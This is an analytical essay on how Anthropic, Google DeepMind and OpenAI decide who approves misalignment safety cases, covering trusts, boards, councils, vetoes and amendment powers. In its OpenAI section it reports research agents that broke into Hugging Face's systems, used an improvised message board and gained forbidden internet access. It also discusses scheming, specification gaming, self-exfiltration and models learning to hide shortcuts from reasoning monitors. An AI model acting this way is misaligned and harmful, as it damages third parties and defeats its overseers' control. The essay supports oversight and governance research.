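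- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

Membership has changed quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that it had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He was still a trustee when Bernanke joined, but was not on the October list. Trustees who serve for less than a year have little time to learn to judge a misalignment safety case, and it takes at least one full cycle of Risk Reports to see whether the company kept the promises in the previous one.

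### Who can overrule the Trust

The main reason to doubt the Trust's power is that stockholders can change it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley and colleagues, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described three ways to make major amendments. The trustees could agree on one with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make one without the trustees' consent, which the article called "a kind of failsafe".

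The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* took its title from a worry about that last option. If a handful of large investors could assemble the necessary votes, they could take away the Trust's powers in a serious conflict, so the Trust could oppose them only on matters they did not care about very much. The Trust would be much safer if the necessary majority was very high. Outsiders could not tell which was true, because the published accounts did not include the exact terms.

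About two years of further documents did not settle this. loops found nothing in the charter that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. So the power to dismantle the Trust had to come from the unpublished trust agreement. A Voting Agreement, also unpublished, might have committed the Trust to choosing directors in particular ways. In early October, loops urged Anthropic to publish both agreements and hoped that the listing would lead it to do so.

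In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The resulting single Class F share carries the founders' 50.1% of the general vote. Its votes count in electing the directors whom the Trust does not choose, but not in electing the Class T directors. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's filing.

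In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Overruling the Trust is presumably one of the limited matters on which employees vote.

Outside investors look unlikely to overrule the Trust. The public's Class A shares carry at most 49.9% of the general vote, and some of those shares belong to the founders. Class N shares, which belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, have no votes except where the law requires them. If overruling the Trust takes more than half of the general votes, outside investors cannot do it without the founders. The founders cannot reach a supermajority with 50.1%, so they also need allies, most likely employees.

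*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that stockholders could override the Trust. After the listing, the concern shifts to Anthropic's seven founders. They include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the last person Anthropic named as its RSO. These two approve Risk Reports, and they would also have a say in whether to overrule trustees who object to one. They would need a majority of the seven founders to agree. Lichtenberg explains that without a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares.

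They would also have to persuade the employees. That is an obstacle because at least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Reports, and some wrote the objections in the internal feedback. But employees usually own shares too, so it is hard to predict how they would vote if delaying a major model threatened the value of those shares.

The Trust should become stronger over the long term. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026, adds that Anthropic has also planned for somebody else gaining control of the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow Anthropic's public benefit provisions, but those provisions would not give anyone the Trust's power to choose the directors.

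### Does the Trust have real power?

Critics can point to three weaknesses besides the possibility of amendment. The trustees left a board seat empty for months, even though they lost their working majority as a result. As of the August report, they had not used their new power to request a review. The Trust is also not publicly known to have blocked anything.

Anthropic defends the Trust mostly by pointing to its design. It describes the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and says that the trustees advise the board and company leaders on critical decisions. Morley and colleagues justified the amendment rules by saying that the Trust was so new that it needed some flexibility, balanced against commitment and durability. Anthropic similarly said in its listing documents that planning for the possible end of the Class T stock was meant to "preserve long-term flexibility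 if circumstances change".

The flexibility argument is reasonable for a new institution. If five people with no financial stake made a serious mistake, somebody should be able to correct it. The argument would be more convincing if the people who could do so were less involved in the decisions the Trust is supposed to check.

No case is publicly known in which the board or the Trust delayed or refused a model, or voted on a Risk Report under the marginal-risk clause. Amodei announced in November that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models, but this would count only if it turned out that directors or trustees had asked for the pause. The lack of a public refusal is weak evidence of how much influence the board and the Trust have. A CEO who knows that the trustees can change the board may drop a risky plan after a private objection, and nobody outside would hear about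 it. The public record would look the same if the Trust approved everything or executives ignored it.

The stakes of a refusal have also risen. Anthropic completed its public share sale in November 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars. Public shareholders can't easily vote out the directors, but they can sell their shares. If the board decided to hold back Larch for six months, the share price would probably fall the same day.

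### Independence, evidence and a binding "no"

Appointments to the board are mostly independent of the CEO, because the Trust can elect and remove most of its members. The founders' share controls the election of the rest. But the Trust's control of most of the board, which is meant to keep it independent of management, also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. According to KSL, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a member of management, on that committee.

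The trustees are independent in a different way, because they choose their own successors, though they consult the company they are supposed to check. They also have much less to gain from a launch. Anthropic says they hold no equity, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service.

By contrast, each co-founder, including those on the board, owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. Since 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, each founder has roughly 1.4%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the sale, that stake would be worth about $21 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about $4 billion. The outside directors don't have founders' shares, but listed companies often pay directors partly in stock, and any who receive stock would also gain from a successful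 launch.

Neither body works directly with the evidence. Directors and trustees can read the internal feedback on a Risk Report to see what the reviewers thought was wrong, but the policy gives neither body its own technical staff. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan heads a drug company and will have seen many arguments about whether a product is safe enough to sell. That experience is useful, but he is not an expert on whether a model is hiding its aims. The policy gives the committee no separate role in approving a safety case.

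The Trust has the same gap. Anthropic originally listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the present Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the October list supports him. Stubbs, a physicist who also advises the US government on national security, may be the trustee best prepared to work through a technical argument. The others would probably have to rely more on company briefings or an external reviewer.

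A "no" from a majority of the board is binding whatever the safety policy contains, but a "no" from the Trust is binding only when marginal risk plays a major role. If the Larch case instead rates the risk "low", a trustee who finds the argument unconvincing can immediately warn the directors and press for an outside review. The reviewers would then have 30 days to comment, and staff could keep using Larch during the review.

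## Google DeepMind: the safety councils, the launch review and Alphabet

Google has a fairly clear rule about approval but does not name the approver, whereas Anthropic names the posts whose holders approve its safety arguments, though it leaves some of their powers unclear. When Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it promised that any model that reached a Critical Capability Level for misuse would go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had reviewed and approved its safety case. Google has since extended the rule to misalignment, and now uses an equally unspecific term for the approver, "the appropriate governance function".

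### Looking for the approver

Version 3.1 of the framework came out in April 2026 and was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed in late July. In a new one-paragraph section on governance, Google describes a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures". Google does not mention a council, committee or job title anywhere in the framework.

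*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the governance section "thin". Readers can't tell from that section who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when teams disagree. The reviewer also noticed that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". This might partly explain the vagueness, since a framework for the whole of Google may need different approvers for different decisions, although Google could still have listed them.

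The best evidence is Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), which says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews new model launches and "approves model releases". So the forum is probably the "governance function" that accepts the risk of a public release. This is an inference, because Google does not mention the forum in the framework, or misalignment in its description of the forum.

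It is less clear who approves risky use inside the company. The framework's glossary defines internal deployments as "model releases restricted to Google employees", so the forum's power over releases could extend to them. But the *Progress Report* describes the forum as reviewing launches, and few people would call a research team's first use of a new model a launch.

### One body that approves and three that advise

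Google has described three other bodies that deal with the safety of advanced AI. The Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council belong to Google DeepMind. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The third body, the AGI Futures Council, is at a higher level and includes directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

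| Body | Chair and members | Described role | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Reviews launches of Google DeepMind's models | Approves releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs in April 2025: Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, senior director of responsibility | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles | Advises |
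| AGI Safety Council | Leader in April 2025: Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Analyses AGI risk and recommends safety measures | Advises |
| AGI Futures Council | Google senior managers and Alphabet directors, not named | Considers the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI | Advises |

The AGI Safety Council's remit is the closest to misalignment, and its leader, Legg, is a scientist who knows the subject well. The council makes recommendations, but Google has not explained whether anyone has to follow them. The Launch Review forum can approve a release, but outsiders don't know whether any of its members could spot a weak argument about a model's aims. If Legg or others from his council also sit on the forum, this is less of a problem. Version 3.1 also doesn't rule out one of the two councils acting as the governance function for some decisions.

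The Responsibility and Safety Council has a broader remit that covers ethics as well as catastrophic risk. Dragan and colleagues describe it as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. That probably helps those teams catch problems early, but it also puts the council close to the work it reviews. Its role falls somewhere between the first line of defence, which builds the model, and the second, which challenges the builders.

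The AGI Futures Council gives "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management on topics including technical safety, scientific moonshots and international standards. Directors and senior managers sit on the council, so they are partly advising themselves. Directors may still benefit from considering the subject before a crisis forces them to. Google does not describe any role for the council in reviewing a particular model.

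Leaders of the two Google DeepMind councils also helped to produce the framework. Staff wrote version 2.0 under leaders including King and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and the company thanked Ibrahim and Legg for their contributions. Anthropic has a similar overlap, which is hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, but it makes the councils' leaders unlikely to assess the framework as outsiders would.

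### When staff need approval to use a model

Google first applied its approval rule to releases outside the company. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported that version 3.0 of its safety framework, in September 2025, extended safety case reviews to "large-scale internal rollouts" of models above certain capability levels. Version 3.1 instead applies the rule to "high-risk" internal deployments, which Google defines as uses by its employees that could enable severe threat scenarios. Its two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research.

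For misalignment, risk is a better test than scale. A misaligned model that helps five engineers build Google's security systems could do far more damage than one that summarises emails for 50,000 people. But judging whether a use is high-risk is harder than counting users, and Google does not name the person who makes that judgement either.

Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level for machine learning research, staff may not begin a high-risk use until the governance function has accepted the remaining risk on the basis of a safety case. As written, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which sets a deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model but does not require the analysis to be finished before staff start work.

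But the approval rule applies only once Google has established that the model has reached the level. Google promises a full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but sets no such deadline for internal use, so staff could use a model for months before it is assessed. Google could notice earlier, because it runs its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development and sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels. It can also look at how much faster its own research is going.

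The "acceleration" threshold can trigger a review only after staff have started using the model for the purpose that needs approval. A model reaches this level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result. The governance function could then stop staff from continuing. The "automation" level avoids this problem because Google can test in advance whether a model can do a research team's work.

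Further development still needs no such approval, although Google has to judge that its security is adequate.

### What changed when misalignment joined machine learning research

Before version 3.1, Google treated misalignment as secondary to its main areas of risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four main areas and then adds "an exploratory approach for misalignment risk". Version 3.1 merged misalignment with machine learning research into one area. The GovAI reviewer assumed that Google did this because the two have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. That seems right, because a model that can run experiments without much supervision has both the skill and the opportunity to interfere with them.

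With the merger, Google also set out how it decides whether to accept misalignment risk at the "Tracked" level, which covers stealth and situational awareness. Google can accept the risk if it concludes either that its safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that such harm would require. The second condition means roughly that the model doesn't have the wrong aims.

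The second way is more worrying because it would let the governance function approve a stealthy model without extra safeguards if tests of its aims looked good, and those are the tests a misaligned model has the most reason to pass.

A model can also reach the Tracked level without being good enough at AI research to reach a critical one. The governance function would then have to accept the remaining risk before release or high-risk internal use, but without a safety case. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this is arguably the most important Tracked level to get right, but its definition is vague and it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The standard is at least cautious, because Google only has to be unable to rule out the danger. Doubt should therefore count against the model, provided somebody is willing to admit it.

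When Google staff assess the remaining risk of misuse, they can consider whether other companies' models already offer the same dangerous help. Google's list of factors for machine learning research and misalignment leaves this out. This makes sense because Google's model may add little danger if a competitor's already explains how to build a weapon, but a competitor's misaligned model doesn't stop Google's from sabotaging Google. The list only gives examples, so staff could still raise the point, but doing so would not trigger a vote by directors, as it can at Anthropic.

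Google recommends very strong security for a model that can automate AI research, but may accept weaker security if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities. Google notes that this security also protects against a model copying itself out of the company. A weaker standard elsewhere in the industry could therefore lower Google's defence against its own model.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon is a recent example of what outsiders can learn about an approval. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September that the model was "rolling out soon". Google made it generally available on 13 October, according to a second post by Kavukcuoglu. About two hours after that post, Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

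The public could read about Argon's safety on the day it was released, though Google had already decided internally to launch it. Google was slower with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released that model without the safety report it had promised governments. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) says the company published a report weeks after release, which an AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome".

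Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on loss of control, which includes misalignment. In it, Google DeepMind assesses the model against its capability levels, looks at how far AI has automated its own research, and then assesses the overall risk of losing control of the model. This last assessment takes about ten pages, around three of which set out the key assumptions. These are useful to an approver because the conclusion may be wrong if any of them is wrong.

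Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of research, and concluded that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. On those findings, Argon should fall below both research thresholds, and the framework would not require a misalignment safety case. The loss-of-control assessment still serves much of the same purpose. Google DeepMind has also published a safety case for an earlier model that covers scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Outside researchers have reviewed that safety case.

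Google DeepMind also includes an alignment assessment, part of which covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach. In specification gaming, a model achieves the goal it was set in a way its developers did not intend.

An approver who reads an assessment like this should ask how the evidence was produced. If a developer were to penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model might learn to mention them less often while taking just as many. Someone who read only the reasoning might then wrongly think the model was behaving better. Google gives monitoring of a model's reasoning as an example of a safeguard for high-risk internal use, so an approver who relies on that safeguard needs to know whether training has made it less reliable.

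Google's own staff wrote the safety account. The report has a separate subsection on independent outside testing for each of three kinds of misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It has no such subsection for the loss-of-control threshold assessment, though it also includes a general subsection on outside testing. Google usually decides whether to use outside evaluators, and has told the OECD that it "may use additional external evaluators" when it needs another opinion on how close a model is to a threshold.

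Google DeepMind organised its loss-of-control assessments of Argon around tests, findings and assumptions, with no heading for who accepted the remaining risk. For the previous generation, Gemini 3, Google wrote in its *Progress Report* that "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy", without identifying "we". The Launch Review forum presumably approved Argon, since it approves model releases. But readers have to combine two documents to infer this, and they still won't know who took part in the decision.

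### Who can overrule a Google council

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which Alphabet owns. No trust or nonprofit above them has its own say over safety. Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and Pichai reports to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the shareholder votes, so they can decide who sits on that board.

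Any of these people could presumably overrule an advisory council by not taking its advice. But Google says that deployments needing the governance function's approval take place "only after" the function has found the remaining risk acceptable. If Pichai ordered staff to release a model after a refusal, Google would be breaking a published commitment.

But Pichai might not need to, because Google has not named the governance function and could decide after a refusal that a more senior group was the "appropriate" one for such an important model. If that group accepted the risk, Google could claim to have followed the framework. The "escalation procedures" might let a worried researcher take a concern past a manager, but they might also let a product leader take a refusal to someone more sympathetic. Google could rule out these ways around a refusal by naming the approver in advance and explaining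 who, if anyone, hears appeals.

No public evidence shows that anyone at Google has used either route, or that the Launch Review forum has ever refused a model. If the forum had sent a model back for more work, outsiders might have seen only a later release date.

### What a large parent company adds

The best argument for Google's arrangement is that the company already had many of the people and processes it needed, whereas a startup has to put them in place while also building its models. Google has lawyers, compliance staff and security teams who know how to stop a product, and it tests its security infrastructure by having people try to break in. Like other listed American companies, Alphabet has a board with an audit committee of independent directors.

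Google also uses a single framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents for legal compliance. The GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomed this. Using one framework should help the compliance staff, because the lawyers and the researchers work from the same text.

Alphabet can also afford to wait, because it earns most of its money from advertising. Six months without a new model would probably hurt it less than it would hurt a company that sells little besides models. That may make it easier for an approver at Google to refuse. But Google puts its models into search and many other products, so delaying one model could annoy a lot of powerful colleagues.

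These advantages mostly help ensure that the process happens. A compliance officer can check that a safety case exists and that the right person approved it before the deadline, but judging the argument takes someone who understands alignment and has no stake in the launch. An experienced organisation can follow a process and still miss the danger, as when the official adviser on the Nimrod aircraft supported the sign-off without having read the reports.

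Google's published arrangements give outside directors no role in approving a model. Alphabet directors sit on the AGI Futures Council, but that council deals with long-term questions. Anthropic's directors don't normally vote on individual models either, but Anthropic promises to send its board and its Trust every Risk Report, including the internal reviewers' criticism. Google's framework contains no such promise to Alphabet's directors. They could ask for the same material, but they would have to know there was something to ask about.

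An established compliance department therefore seems an advantage, but a poor substitute for an independent person who reads the safety case. Alphabet could easily have both, for instance by giving one outside director and a technical adviser a vote on any model that needs a misalignment safety case.

### Appointments, money, evidence and refusals

Google has not published who appoints or can remove the members of the Launch Review forum. The known leaders of the two Google DeepMind councils are company executives, so their jobs depend on the managers who want models to ship. Shareholders elect Alphabet's directors, including those on the AGI Futures Council, but the founders' votes can decide the result.

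Senior people at Google generally own Alphabet shares. A single model affects Alphabet's share price less than it would affect the value of a company whose whole business is AI, so the financial pressure on any one decision is probably weaker than at Anthropic. Professional pressure may be just as strong. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and he would be advising on the kind of system he has spent his career trying to build.

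Google's insiders appear to have good access to the evidence, but they are not independent. A scientist inside the company leads the AGI Safety Council, and the safety researchers who write the assessments work in the same organisation. Alphabet's directors are further from both the launch and the data, and Google does not describe any technical staff who work for them.

Under the framework, a refusal by the governance function is binding, while advice from the three councils is not. But outsiders would struggle to notice if a refusal were overridden, because they don't know who would issue it.

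### Larch at Google

Larch, the hypothetical model that can do the work of the company's whole research staff, would clearly reach Google's automation level. Google would then need a misalignment safety case. Reinforcement learning could continue in the meantime because further development doesn't require approval of the safety case.

The research teams want thousands of copies working on Larch's successor by Monday. That is automated machine learning research, one of Google's examples of high-risk internal deployment, so the governance function would have to approve the safety case before the copies started. It would be hard for a team in a hurry to defend describing thousands of copies as mere assistants to its engineers.

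Even if Legg's council reads the case, shares the dissenting reviewer's doubts and recommends waiting, the Launch Review forum could still approve the use on Sunday evening, assuming the forum is the right body. Google doesn't promise that the reviewer's objection will reach the forum or that the forum must answer it.

If the forum refuses instead, the research teams could ask Hassabis or Pichai to take the question to a more senior group. The product team might suggest starting with a few trusted testers outside the company, since Google can skip the full capability assessment for small, low-risk trials. But the governance function would still have to accept the risk of such a trial, and for a model as capable as Larch it would need to see a safety case.

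The product team's argument that a competitor is about to launch something similar would carry less weight here than in a misuse case. It could help more in the discussion about security. Google recommends its highest security level for a model like Larch, but the team could argue that a lower level is adequate because competitors protect their models less well.

If the governance function approves Larch's safety case, the framework does not require Google to tell anyone outside the company. Google aims to inform governments when a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but approval would mean the governance function had decided that Larch does not pose one.

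## OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders and vetoes over training

OpenAI, unlike Google, has published who makes the final decision about a model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide, and they do not have to follow the recommendation or wait for it. These rules come from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which mostly covers releasing models. In September 2026, after models under test broke into another company's systems, OpenAI proposed a separate procedure for training, in which several executives would each have a veto.

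### From test results to a recommendation

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents that only staff will use, if they substantially advance what AI systems can do. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the SAG decides. This is one of the few decisions it makes on its own.

Staff first run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads the report and can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is insufficient, the group can request a "deep dive", such as a study by outside evaluators.

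For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They match each of these to the safeguards against it, present evidence that the safeguards work, and estimate the residual risk. Where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, this report does the job of a misalignment safety case. Staff can build it from five kinds of claim:

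- The model is not able to carry out the harm on its own.
- It applies human values consistently, even in unfamiliar situations, and shows very few signs of deception.
- It follows instructions reliably, and its instructions rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems watch its actions closely enough to stop it.
- It does not have the access it would need.

The claims have to cover every plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI suggests ways to test each one. To test the monitoring, for example, researchers could train an agent to be hostile and see whether the monitors catch it.

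The specific safeguards OpenAI lists depend on what the model is good at. A model rated "High" for cyberattacks needs safeguards against misalignment before staff use it on a large scale. A model rated "High" for AI self-improvement helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. The only safeguard OpenAI lists for it is strong security. A general rule still requires sufficient safeguards before any "High" model goes into use, but the lack of a specific safeguard against misalignment is surprising, because a model that helps every researcher has many chances to tamper with their work.

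After reviewing both reports, the SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones. It also considers what other developers have already released, so marginal risk is part of its ordinary judgement. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible advice for people who review many launches, but OpenAI is also asking safety reviewers to protect the schedule, which the product team already does.

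### What leaders can do with the advice

Under Appendix B of the framework, "OpenAI Leadership" makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk and whether to deploy. The appendix defines leadership as the CEO (Sam Altman) or a person the CEO designates, so one person can make these decisions.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and OpenAI expects the chair's role to rotate. The chair makes the group's final decisions as needed, so leadership could receive a recommendation to deploy even if several members had doubts. The SAG has to explain its recommendations, but Appendix B does not require it to record who disagreed.

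OpenAI's rules let its leaders overrule the SAG or decide without its participation. According to the appendix, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by delaying it. The board can reverse the leaders' decisions.

Employees have a better chance than the public of noticing an override. OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and staff can request a summary of its recommendation on a model, with limits for very sensitive information. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying the model, but it doesn't promise to publish the SAG's recommendation.

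OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, sounds stricter. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. Staff must also write down why the risk is acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. But the SAG's recommendations only "inform" this justification, and OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for more on who decides.

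The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, called on OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the SAG. The group's refusals would then be binding, but the group would still not be independent, because leadership would choose its members every year and could replace people who refused too often. Letting the board's safety committee appoint the members would probably help as much as removing the override.

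The SAG also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. One report said that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which it set up in 2023 to study catastrophic risks, but this is disputed. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, but that does not show how many people still do the work. If the testers now belong to the teams that build the models, the SAG may receive the same reports as before, but from people who are less free to be critical.

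### The decisions before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

People at OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Two employees had warned top executives about security months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), but the executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

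Later warnings came from the models' own behaviour. OpenAI reconstructed the dates in a technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nobody made the importance of this clear to the leaders who handled the later incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
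| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew about |
| 7 July | The known gaps now had fixes | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that it was involved.

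Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the decision of 27 June. It was a bad decision, but an understandable one for someone on call to make. The test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, so responders would have expected some suspicious activity. The important question was whether the agents were doing things nobody had asked them to do, which is an alignment question. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that responding to it can require expertise from several teams.

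OpenAI's summary of the incident does not mention the SAG. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the inquiry, and a week later it promised to review the results with both the committee and the SAG. By late August, the investigation and the fixes had been through the company's safety governance process. None of this shows that anyone consulted either body before the tests resumed on 7 July.

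The framework gave staff little reason to ask, because its main checkpoint comes before deployment and nobody planned to deploy this model outside the company. OpenAI can choose to apply the framework during development, but only if it expects a severe risk at that stage. In practice, whoever was on call decided whether a misaligned model could keep running.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, responders would have needed a good reason to let the test continue on 27 June, which they did because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models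 reached Hugging Face's systems.

### The pauses in August and September

OpenAI's leaders then stopped some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company meant to deploy. The reasons were the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while staff did smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment.

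The pause was also about misalignment more generally. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman had said unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, thought even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. If he is right, the staff's ability to resign may have restrained the company at least as much as any committee did.

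The other pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI imposed it after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The public heard about it more than a week after it began.

Both pauses delayed OpenAI's work, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as publicity. They are evidence that its current leaders are willing to pause, but much weaker evidence that anyone could force them to. In the August announcement, OpenAI doesn't credit the SAG with asking for the pause.

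In August, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had apparently not published the rewrite by 28 September, when it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The 2025 procedure, which lets leadership override the SAG, was therefore still the published one when OpenAI proposed its new rules for training.

### A safety case for every training run

OpenAI published those rules on 28 September as guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning. They apply before a run starts and before it continues, so they cover a stage that the release procedure mostly misses. The fullest description of the steps here is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

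1. The training team writes a safety case. It has to cover how the team trains the model to be aligned, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the model during the run.
2. Someone else writes a dissenting report, looking for holes in the case and giving an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers the dissenting report.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

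In the alignment part of the safety case, staff check the training data and automated graders for flaws that would reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. In the containment part, they describe the layers of security around the model and how testers keep trying to break them. They also keep tamper-proof records of what the agents did, which would help reconstruct an event like the Hugging Face incident.

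A safety case can also become invalid after the leaders have approved it. If staff discover a new security hole that undermines the case, the guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run immediately. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The automatic pause would not have helped in June, because the on-call staff did respond and decided that the test could continue.

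The dissenting report is the best part of the procedure. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it would require the people who wrote the case to answer objections before the executives decide, which makes it harder to ignore a reviewer who spots a weak claim. The dissenter needs enough time, access and independence from the training team to do the job properly. A dissenter who hopes to work on the next training run might avoid serious criticism and report only minor problems.

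Writing a harsh report also takes some courage, and events soon after the guidelines appeared may have discouraged people. Jasmine Wang, who co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, was one of three safety and alignment employees the company dismissed in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SAG and other oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they broke the company's norms. They write that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, staff who aren't sure what the company allows will probably be more careful about what they put in a dissenting report.

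### What was already in force

卜 describes the steps as requirements, but OpenAI worded them more cautiously, writing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) also describes the vetoes as powers senior managers should have. Its article *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) says OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into practice and expected to adjust them.

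Some of the safeguards the case relied on were firmer. Since August, OpenAI had required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. The monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing power this work uses, which is a substantial expense.

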